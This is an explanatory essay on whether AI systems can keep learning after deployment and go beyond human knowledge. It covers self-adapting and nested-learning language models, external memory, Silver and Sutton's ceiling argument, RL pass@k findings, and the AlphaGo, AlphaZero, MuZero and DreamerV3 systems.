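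According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Richard Sutton, a co-author of the plasticity paper, says the ideas behind continual backpropagation make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The paper doesn't establish that, because its ImageNet experiment never retested old categories, and its 100-category experiment kept training on them so that forgetting would not affect the result. Resetting only little-used units limits the damage from the resets, but ordinary updates would still change the value of *a* from 3 to 5 in the delivery example.

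### Language models that change themselves

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model write its own training material. Given a passage, the model lists implications of it, and software trains the model on the list. The model then answers questions without seeing the passage. RL rewards the lists that led to the best answers, so the model gradually learns to write material that it can learn from. With a model of 7 billion weights, the percentage of correct answers was:

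| Training material | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own implications, before RL | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's own implications, after RL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, so training on the text of Monday's correction alone would probably fail too. Even with the best method, the model got more than half the questions wrong, although it could understand the same passages well when they were in its input. A saved copy would have been far more reliable for plain facts. When the researchers gave the model one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined. Each trial of a list took 30 to 45 seconds because it required training and testing a new version of the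 model.

Zweiger and colleagues also let a model with 1 billion weights choose how to train itself on ARC-AGI puzzles. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5% after reinforcement learning. But they had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and they tested it on only eight.

Tandon and colleagues use the input as training data. As their model reads a long text, it predicts each next token and updates some of its weights after about every 1,000 tokens. Attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens, so the model must store older information in its weights. The updates affect parts of the last quarter of the network, and fixed blocks alongside them protect what the model learned in pretraining. Pretraining prepares the model for these updates by adjusting the starting weights to make the loss small after them rather than before. In a small demonstration without attention,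 updating an unprepared model helped only slightly, while a prepared one did almost as well as a model with full attention.

In a model with 3 billion weights, the method benefited from longer inputs as much as full attention did, and it was 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens. But the model starts each new text from the same weights, so it keeps nothing it learned from earlier texts unless someone saves the changed weights and deals with forgetting.

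In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare an LLM to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form new lasting ones. They describe a transformer as learning at two speeds. Attention adapts to every token, while the trained weights never change during use. Their design, Hope, adds speeds in between, so that some blocks update often and adapt quickly while others update rarely and retain information for longer.

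In one test, models learned Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with little written material, from texts in the input. An ordinary model could translate from either language when it studied only that one, but its performance dropped sharply after it studied both in succession. A Hope model with three additional levels of memory also studied both in succession, and it almost matched the ordinary model's performance with one language at a time. This is progress against forgetting, but the model studied the languages just before the test, so the result is little evidence of whether it would retain them through a week of other work.

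Behrouz and colleagues also trained Hope from scratch with up to 1.3 billion weights. At that size, it averaged 58.0% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4% for a transformer. The transformer was still better at retrieving details from its input. For example, it scored 71.4 to Hope's 65.9 on a test of extracting information from web pages.

The largest model in these three studies had 8 billion weights, far fewer than the hundreds of billions in large commercial models. Several of the *Nested Learning* researchers work at Google, but according to Tom's Guide in October 2026, AI models still don't automatically update their underlying knowledge when they encounter something new.

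### How much data does learning take?

A correction at work is often a single sentence, but pretraining is a very slow way to learn. A child who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 73 million by her tenth birthday. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, which Behrouz and colleagues adapted, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 150,000 times as many as the child heard.

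The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because the child also sees, touches and moves things, and has a brain shaped by evolution. The model also ends up knowing far more law and chemistry than any ten-year-old. Still, children learn to talk without trillions of words.

A defender of the arrival claim can reply that slow learning doesn't make the result less intelligent. Someone who took twenty years to master chess plays as well as someone who reached the same strength in five. This seems right for abilities that the model already has, unless one defines intelligence as Chollet does.

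The reply doesn't address cases where there is little to learn from. No one can supply a million examples of one firm's rule about Norwegian invoices, or of a disease that doctors first saw last month. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, point out that a deployed agent usually meets each situation only once, because nobody can reset the real world. Their system therefore stores records of what happened and trains on them repeatedly, and they found this critical for learning from few examples.

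Current LLMs can learn quickly from their input but only slowly through their weights. GPT-6 Astra, for example, quickly succeeded at the ARC-AGI-3 games without any change to its weights. The difficulty is making this quick learning last.

### Are notes enough?

One approach is to leave the weights unchanged and give the model an external memory. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents used such a memory to store corrections and reports of whether they had succeeded. With Mistral Large, their success rate on a single attempt was 2.6 times that of an agent that could only search a fixed set of documents. Claude Sonnet 5 improved too. The memory also enabled agents to solve 22 of the 84 tasks they had previously failed.

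People can also read notes, correct them and move them to a better model when one comes out. But notes don't entirely prevent interference. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) studies an agent that revises written instructions for itself after feedback and has to decide which tasks each instruction applies to. A revision that helps with one family of tasks can hurt another, so the researchers measure both effects.

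Sutton thinks a system has to keep learning after it is put to work. He and Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be an approximation that needs continual updating. Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, also doubts that long inputs and external memory will be enough.

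The complexity of the world is a good argument against a system that stops learning, but it doesn't show that the learning has to take place in the weights, since written notes can also be updated every day. To rule out notes, Sutton would need the further premise that some of what an agent must learn can't be usefully written down. This is plausible for skills. A radiologist can't pass on her eye for a faint fracture by writing a page of advice, and a frozen model given that page would have to detect the fracture with the abilities it already had. The premise is much less plausible for the rule about Norwegian customers.

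Hassabis thinks continual learning may take a new breakthrough, but he is sure that large pretrained models will be a key component of AGI. He told Kantrowitz that a system should store only the important things, as the brain does.

Researchers have only begun to directly compare updating a model's weights with keeping its experience in the input. Fallah and colleagues found that updating the weights led to better performance on later tasks and less forgetting, but they tested this on a single adversarial task. This doesn't contradict *Learning on the Job*, whose agents beat a fixed document collection but weren't compared with an agent that changed its weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) tests both approaches under the same conditions and suggests that they can work together, because RL with verifiable rewards can improve how an agent uses its retained experience.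 In the office, that would mean keeping the Norwegian rule in a file and training the agent to check the file before it sends an offer to Bergen.

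## Does human data limit what a model can learn?

A model that updated its weights every day would still learn only from people if people wrote everything it read. David Silver thinks this puts a ceiling on what it could know. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model trained to imitate people reproduces what people know.
2. What people know is limited, and some of it is wrong.
3. So imitation can't take a model beyond human knowledge or correct the errors in it.

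Silver gives the example of a society where everyone believes the Earth is flat. A model trained on that society's writing would also describe the Earth as flat, and more such writing would only make it more confident. In *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, Kahn (2026) quotes him as saying that AIs must "figure things out for themselves" to go beyond what humans know. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) quotes Silver and Sutton as writing that an agent without feedback from the real world becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

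Human judgement can also limit what a model learns. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators took for a mistake, but it turned out to be a key to winning the game. As Kahn points out, people asked to rate such a move might give it a thumbs-down, and training on their ratings would then discourage it. Training avoids this problem when a program checks who won or whether the code ran, even if the model first learned from human text.

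The argument's conclusion is ambiguous because a model could go beyond people in two ways. The much easier way is to do a task better than anyone it learned from. The other is to discover something that none of them knew.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton gave a historical reason to distrust human knowledge in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, he argues that lasting breakthroughs in AI have come from learning and search methods that improve with more computing power, rather than from human insight that researchers built in. In chess, for example, researchers spent years encoding what masters know, but their programs lost to ones that mainly searched through more positions.

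Sutton doesn't think his essay supports LLMs, though many people cite it in their favour because next-token prediction is a general method that can use enormous amounts of computing. He told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that LLMs are clearly a way of using massive computation but also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make LLMs another example of the bitter lesson.

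Patel replied that supporters of LLMs also expect most future computing to go into learning from experience, but want to start that learning from an LLM. Sutton conceded that starting with human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but said that in practice it always has been. His explanation, which he admitted was speculation, was that people get locked into it.

I would not put much weight on the historical pattern here, a cautious reader might say, because the earlier cases are different.

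Programmers wrote the knowledge in old chess programs by hand, whereas an LLM learns from text using a general method. LLMs therefore follow Sutton's advice about methods and depart from it only in the source of their data.

Silver and Sutton's own example also partly supports Patel. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics, combines a pretrained language model with the learning algorithm from AlphaZero. The Decoder reports that AlphaProof learned briefly from human proofs, generated over 100 million further proof steps through its own exploration, and outperformed systems trained only on curated human data. Experience evidently added a great deal, but human data was a useful starting point. A proper test of the bitter lesson would compare a system that starts from text with one that starts from nothing, using equal computing power and a wide range of tasks. Nobody has yet shown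 a text-free system general enough for this comparison.

### How an imitator can beat its teachers

Suppose five judges each answer 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

so a majority vote is right 68% of the time, more often than any of the judges. With 101 such judges, it would be right about 98% of the time.

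A model that perfectly imitated the five judges would not get this benefit. It would give each answer as often as they do, as if it picked a judge at random for each question, so it would be right 60% of the time. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that if a model exactly reproduces the average behaviour of a group of equally represented experts, its expected score is the average of theirs, so it can't beat the best of them. The first premise of the ceiling argument is therefore correct in this idealised setting.

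But software can adjust a model's probabilities before sampling from them. A setting called *temperature*, written τ, replaces each probability p with a number proportional to p^(1/τ). If a model gives three chess moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 66%, 24% and 11%. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always plays the 50% move. The players it imitates choose that move most often, so a low temperature works like a majority vote.

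Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small transformers to continue written records of chess games from Lichess. They gave the models neither the rules nor a picture of the board, and removed games by players above a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached ratings of around 1,500.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the expected chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. One would expect this if weak players often play sensibly and then blunder at an important moment. Different players blunder in different ways, so a vote removes many blunders.

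A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. The researchers suspect that its training games were too similar. They did find less variety in the moves, though they could measure this only in positions that occurred often. A player rated 1,000 may resemble a player rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 2,000 has ideas that a player rated 1,500 lacks, and voting can't supply them.

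Voting can even make answers less accurate. If each of the five judges is right only 40% of the time on some kind of question, the majority is right 32% of the time. And if they all learned the same mistake from the same textbook, they will all vote for the wrong answer, as in Silver's example of a flat-Earth society. Zhang and colleagues similarly concede that removing errors is no evidence that a model can produce solutions that a human expert could not devise.

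Another difficulty is that real writing usually contains disagreement. In *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult*, Brette imagines a body of text that says both that the Earth is round and that it is flat. A model trained on it will answer differently depending on the prompt. The wording of a question affects which writers influence the answer, so a question phrased the way a flat-Earther would phrase it may get a flat-Earther's answer. Instruction tuning can make a model favour the more reliable writers, but somebody first has to know which writers are reliable.

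### Conclusions that nobody wrote down

Text also contains observations, which can contradict what its writers believe. In the third century BC, Eratosthenes knew that at midday on midsummer's day the sun was directly overhead in Syene but about 7.2 degrees, or one fiftieth of a circle, from overhead in Alexandria. If the cities were 5,000 stadia apart and the sun's rays were parallel, the Earth's circumference had to be 50 × 5,000 = 250,000 stadia.

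A flat-Earth society could have recorded the angles of shadows in two cities in separate books. A model that only repeated majority opinion would ignore these observations, but one that could reason might combine them and infer that something was wrong. It would still need a reason to favor the round-Earth explanation, since a small, nearby sun above a flat Earth would also produce different angles. Shadows from a third city, which might also be in the books, would help because the two theories predict different angles there.

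"What people know" can mean what any one person knows, what all people know between them, or everything that follows from what they have recorded. The ceiling argument works only if a model can't learn things in the third category, and it gives no reason why a model couldn't. A model can't get an observation from text if nobody has made it and it doesn't follow from existing ones. Silver's flat-Earth example is convincing only if the society's books contain no evidence against the belief, or if the model can't use that evidence.

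People have also built up knowledge over generations by copying their elders and making small changes. Patel cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on seal hunting in the Arctic, which involves too many steps for anyone to work out by thinking. Sutton accepts this account but regards imitation as a small addition to trial and error. They disagree about which contributes more. For LLMs, researchers can partly measure this by comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning.

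### Does reinforcement learning find new solutions?

A common measure in these comparisons is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A high score at large k, the number of attempts, shows that a model can find a solution, even if it rarely does.

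Imagine two problems that a pretrained model solves on 2% of attempts. RL raises its success on problem A to 90% but eliminates its success on problem B:

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The model can now solve only one of the problems, though anyone who looked only at single attempts would conclude that it had become much more capable.

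In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Models trained with RLVR did better on the first attempt, but their starting models solved more problems when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a starting model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, first-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

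Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solved problems in a set of school mathematics. The starting model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, compared with 23 of 25 for the RL-trained model. In programming, a solution has to pass a whole set of tests, which is nearly impossible by guessing. The reduced variety of the RL-trained model's output doesn't fully explain the result either. When the researchers raised that model's temperature until its output was as varied as the starting model's, it still solved fewer problems over many attempts.

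In these experiments, training a model on worked solutions from a stronger model did extend what it could do. This counts somewhat against the experience claim, because imitation taught new ways of reasoning and trial and error didn't. But it doesn't explain how the stronger model got its abilities.

One reply is that making existing solutions more likely can eventually produce new ones. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time. It would complete the proof about six times in a million attempts, so it would almost always fail even with 256 attempts. If RL on easier problems raised its success rate on each step to 90%, it would complete the proof 35% of the time. The model would then often finish a proof it almost never finished before, using only steps it could already produce. *Curriculum* training, which moves from easier problems to harder ones, is one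 way to use this effect. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such training can take a model beyond its initial abilities.

Another reply is that the training was too short. A coding model that Yue and colleagues tested had trained for 832 steps. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a wide variety of tasks. They report that it solved some problems that the starting model couldn't solve no matter how many attempts it made. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would have this effect, and suggested that better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might also help.

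These results are therefore good evidence about short training runs on models of up to 32 billion weights in early 2025, but weaker evidence about the much larger systems of 2026, which are trained on long tasks with tools. They also don't show that RL made only superficial improvements, because a model that finds a proof on its first attempt is far more useful than one that finds it once in 256 attempts, particularly when no program can pick out the correct one.

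### Open problems in mathematics

A model shouldn't be able to copy the answer to an open mathematical problem, because nobody has published one. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 open problems posed by Erdős in a run with a fixed budget. Then, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, all produced by a model it has not made public.

Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so an error in the reasoning is very unlikely. People still have to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims and that the result is new, since an old remark turned out to have already answered one Erdős problem. Mathematicians have to read the proofs in the other manuscripts, and OpenAI has warned that these could contain errors, according to The Next Web. As of 7 October, mathematicians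 had had the collection for a day, so it was too early to know how much of it was correct, new and important.

The Erdős result gives a better idea of reliability than a collection of 722 successes, even if they all hold up, because it includes the failures. Its success rate of 3% (2 of 68) is low for a tool but remarkable for problems that mathematicians had left unsolved. A larger budget might have raised the rate, for the same reason that pass@256 is higher than pass@1.

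If even a few of these results are correct and new, systems that started from human text have found things that no person knew. That would refute the broad version of the ceiling argument, which says that starting from human data permanently limits a model. The narrow version, which is about imitation alone, could still be true, because OpenAI also trains its models with RL and gives them a lot of computing power to search for solutions.

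Sutton would not be much troubled either. He told Patel that mathematics is different because it consists of working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned". For example, a biologist has to run an experiment to find out whether a compound is toxic, while a mathematician can check a proof by reasoning alone.

Such trials can be slow, costly or dangerous. In *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025), the physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad considers letting an RL system control the magnets that steer protons around CERN's Large Hadron Collider. One wrong action could send the protons into a wall and melt the beam pipe. The physicist Kyle Cranmer expects RL to work well where experiments are fast and practically free. Games and formal proofs fit that description better than most of science does.

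### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis has proposed a test of scientific discovery. As The Free Press Journal (2026) describes it, developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could independently derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

The year 1911 is well chosen because the ingredients of general relativity, and one observation to check it against, were already in print. Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit was turning by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain. Averaging the opinions of physicists would not have produced the theory, since hardly any of them were looking for it.

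A success would count heavily against both the ceiling argument and the claim that only new experience can lead to great discoveries, because the system would have drawn a revolutionary conclusion from old text. Astronomers would still have needed new observations to confirm predictions such as the bending of starlight.

A failure would be harder to interpret. Much less text survives from before 1911 than developers use today, so the system might fail because it is a poor language model. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would also have failed. The test is also hard to run fairly. A modern edition of an old book may have an introduction that mentions Einstein's theory, and modern physics exercises used for RL could reveal the method. Even a question such as "Could gravity be a curvature of space and time?" would supply the most important idea.

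### How much text is left?

Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, quotes Silver and Sutton's claim that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge available from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit". The Decoder notes that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was already talking about "peak data" in 2024. These worries concern the supply of data. Developers could run out of new text long before a model had drawn every useful conclusion from what it had read, or they could keep finding more text that taught it nothing new.

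In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. The 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3 equal a twentieth of the central estimate.

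The estimate depends on how strictly developers filter for quality and how often they can usefully reuse the same text. It also leaves out private messages and company records, such as the OpenAI code on which pretraining loss was still falling in 2026. The shortage is likely to be worse in specialised fields, because only a small part of those 300 trillion tokens is advanced mathematics or reports of experiments. Harris reports that Silver would want a different approach even if human data were plentiful. Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that supplying a machine with what people already know doesn't answer how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

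## What have systems learned without human examples in games and simulated worlds?

Silver's best evidence that machines can learn on their own comes from board games. Between 2015 and 2019, he and his colleagues at DeepMind built AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero. Each program used less human knowledge than the one before, and played no worse. The team also published lists of the human knowledge that remained, so readers can check how much each program relied on it.

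### AlphaGo's human start

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

DeepMind first trained one of AlphaGo's networks to imitate human players by predicting their moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and RL made its winning moves more likely. A second network learned from self-play games to predict the winner from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo used both networks to search through possible continuations. It also ran rollouts, which are fast, rough games played to the end, to see who tended to win.

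AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, according to course notes from the University of Alberta. So a system that started from human examples had surpassed the best human players, with the help of self-play and search. It was still unclear whether the system had needed those examples, or whether they had even held it back.

### How AlphaGo Zero learns

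Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started again with random weights and no human games (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). They also dropped the rollouts and the hand-designed input features, and merged the two networks into one (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*).

This network takes a position s, including the last few board states and whose turn it is, and produces two outputs:

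(p, v) = f(s)

Here p is a list of probabilities for the 362 possible moves, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The value v estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

Before each move, the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which consists of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves through a tree of positions that earlier simulations have examined. At every position, it chooses the move a with the highest total of

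Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value that earlier simulations found after this move. P(s, a) is the probability the network gave the move, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and the sum counts the tries of all moves from that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. Everything after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that the network gave a high probability but the search has rarely tried.

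Suppose the search has made 100 tries from a position with three moves, and c is 1. The square root of 100 is 10, so the totals are:

| Move | Average value | Network's probability | Tries | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 50% | 70 | 0.5 × 10 / 71 = 0.07 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.20 | 30% | 25 | 0.3 × 10 / 26 = 0.12 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.10 | 20% | 5 | 0.2 × 10 / 6 = 0.33 | 0.43 |

The search picks C, although C has the lowest average so far. It then chooses moves in the same way from the position after C until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. The network evaluates that position once, and the program includes the value in the average of every move along the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. If the new value is −0.50 for our player, C's average falls from 0.10 to 0 and its bonus falls to 0.29, so the next simulation will choose A.

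After all the simulations, the program turns the number of tries into probabilities:

π(a) ∝ N(s, a)^(1/τ)

The temperature τ works as it did in the chess experiment with imitators. For the first 30 moves of a training game, τ is 1, so if the search tried move A 1,000 times, B 400 times and C 200 times, the program plays them with probabilities of 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%. After that, τ is close to zero and the program plays the most-tried move.

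When the game ends, the program labels every position in it with z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Gradient descent then reduces

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ × Σ θᵢ²

where the θᵢ are the network's weights. The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. If the network estimated 0.2 and the player won, this term is 0.8² = 0.64. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search's. With the network at 50%, 30% and 20%, it comes to 0.935, and a network that matched the search exactly would reduce it to 0.900. The third term is a small penalty that discourages large weights.

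The network learns by imitating the moves the search chooses, which are usually somewhat better than its own because the search looks ahead. It would learn nothing from imitating its own moves. As the network improves, the search improves too and gives it better moves to imitate. The rules of the game determine each result, z, so the network also learns from a signal that doesn't depend on its own estimates.

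### What the human games were worth

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0, using 4 of Google's specialised chips while the older version used 48. A person who played five games a day for fifty years would play about 91,000 games, so the program had played more than fifty times as many.

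Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to predict human moves. It predicted professional moves correctly 54% of the time, compared with 49% for the self-taught network, but the self-taught program played better within a day. The comparison is a little unfair to imitation, since the human games that network trained on came mostly from amateurs.

AlphaGo Master was a tougher opponent. It used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 after training for 40 days on 29 million games. This is probably the best case for Sutton's view that human knowledge gets in the way. It isn't a clean test, though, because Master also kept the hand-designed features and the rollouts, which may be what held it back.

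AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go, including standard corner sequences, and came to prefer some previously unknown variations. Surprisingly, it mastered ladders, which are forced chases that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although human beginners learn to read them early.

Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from search. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the full program with search scored 5,185. The network alone, playing its most probable move, scored 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui. Because search relies on an exact simulation of Go, the program needed that simulation to play at its best as well as to learn.

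Silver and colleagues supplied that simulation by giving the program the complete rules, a list of legal moves in each position and a precise way of scoring finished games. They also designed the network for a 19×19 grid and turned each training position into eight by rotating and reflecting the board, which makes no difference in Go.

### AlphaZero and three games

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They removed the symmetry trick because pawns move only forward and a reflected chess position may not be equivalent to the original. They also stopped tuning the search for each game, with small exceptions. AlphaZero learned to predict the expected result instead of the probability of winning, because chess and shogi (Japanese chess) allow draws.

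AlphaZero still started with considerable built-in knowledge. Its designers gave it the complete rules, a network shaped like the board, and inputs and outputs that encoded how each piece moves. They also used the typical number of legal moves in a game to set how much random noise the program added to encourage exploration. They list the rules among the things they provided, although Harris writes that AlphaZero never learned the rules from anyone.

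The final results are in Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published in *Science* in 2018:

| Game | Opponent | Result for AlphaZero | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, a world-champion program | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws | About 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo, a world-champion program | Won 91.2% of games | About 12 hours |
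| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days of training | Won 61% of games | About 13 days |

The training times are short only because DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate the games. Nine hours on 5,000 chips equals more than five years on one chip. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, or nearly 1,400 every second.

AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish, and still beat it with a tenth of the thinking time. It discovered the common human openings by itself. It also sacrificed pieces for long-term advantages in ways that earlier programs rarely did, and Kahn reports that chess players often call its style "alien".

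AlphaZero used one general learning algorithm for several games, and *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it with first showing that a game program can be both general and strong. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network couldn't play Go. The algorithm also assumed two players, a final result and no hidden information. Legg and Hutter measure intelligence across a wide range of environments, and each trained AlphaZero network would score poorly by that standard.

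### MuZero and a learned world model

AlphaZero's search asked a simulator what the board would look like after each move. A robot or an office assistant has no such simulator to consult. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, therefore had their program, MuZero, learn a substitute from experience. It has three parts:

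- s⁰ = h(observations) turns the recent history of the game into a list of internal numbers.
- (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ) predicts the immediate reward and the next internal state after an imagined action.
- (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ) gives move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero.

To consider a three-move sequence, MuZero applies h once and g three times, without computing the resulting board positions. During training, it does the same for the next five actions of a game it has actually played. Gradient descent then brings its predicted rewards closer to the observed rewards, its predicted values closer to the later outcome, and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices.

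MuZero's loss only requires the internal state to support predictions that matter for planning, not to describe the board, so MuZero may represent a position in a way that would make no sense to a chess player. The networks that predicted orbits and Othello moves seemed to learn only as much about the world as their predictions needed. MuZero does this by design. With this approach, it matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, using a smaller network.

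The same algorithm also learned to play 57 Atari video games from images of the screen. It beat the previous best method in 42 of them, and its median score was about 20 times that of human testers. It trained on 20 billion frames, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A version that trained on 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play, still had a median score seven times that of the testers.

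In Go, the learned model remained reliable in searches up to a hundred times longer than those in training. In Atari, longer searches stopped helping after about 100 simulations, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model was less accurate there. Planning with learned models may therefore be harder in messier environments, where errors are likely to be larger.

The board-game version of MuZero did without the rules only while it was planning ahead, so its designers' claim that it learned "without any knowledge of the game rules" isn't quite right. It played its training games in a program that enforced the rules and reported the winner. It could also look up the legal moves in the current position, though not in the positions it imagined.

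| Program | Human contributions removed | Human contributions that remained |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | | Human games, hand-designed features, rollouts, the full rules |
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games, hand-designed features, rollouts | Full rules and scoring, a grid-shaped network, the symmetries of Go |
| AlphaZero | The symmetries of Go, most tuning for each game | Full rules, a grid-shaped network, an encoding of how pieces move |
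| MuZero | The rules while planning | A working copy of each game, legal moves in the current position, the result or score |

### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is closer to ordinary life than Go is. A player explores a large world made of blocks, sees only a small part of it at a time, and starts each game in a different world. To get a diamond, the player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better one, find and smelt iron, make an iron pickaxe, and dig deep underground. A player acting at random would almost never complete this sequence.

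*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner et al., 2025) reports that DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations. DreamerV3 learns a world model that compresses each image into a short code and predicts the next code and reward after an action. It uses this model for practice, whereas MuZero uses its model to search before it acts. A second network chooses actions in short imagined sequences, and training makes the actions that lead to high predicted rewards more likely. The agent can therefore practise many imagined continuations of each moment it experienced.

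The same settings worked on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots. This is better evidence of generality than success in Minecraft, because developers usually have to adjust an RL algorithm for each new kind of task.

The agent still relied on help from people. It earned a reward for each of 12 milestones on the way to the diamond, such as its first log and its first iron pickaxe, so the designers had in effect shown it which steps to take. They also made blocks break faster than normal, because an agent that chooses its actions partly at random struggles to hold a button down long enough. Even with this help, the agent didn't find a diamond every time, while an expert player usually can.

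OpenAI had earlier trained an agent on about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos and then with RL. It learned to make diamond tools, a step beyond collecting diamonds. Human examples were useful for learning this game but evidently not necessary.

### A learning rule that nobody wrote

In all these systems, people wrote the loss. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, a *Nature* paper on which Silver is a co-author, let a machine find the learning rule instead. They used two learning loops, one inside the other:

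θ′ = θ − α × ∇L(θ; η)

η changes in the direction that increases the reward earned by the agent with weights θ′

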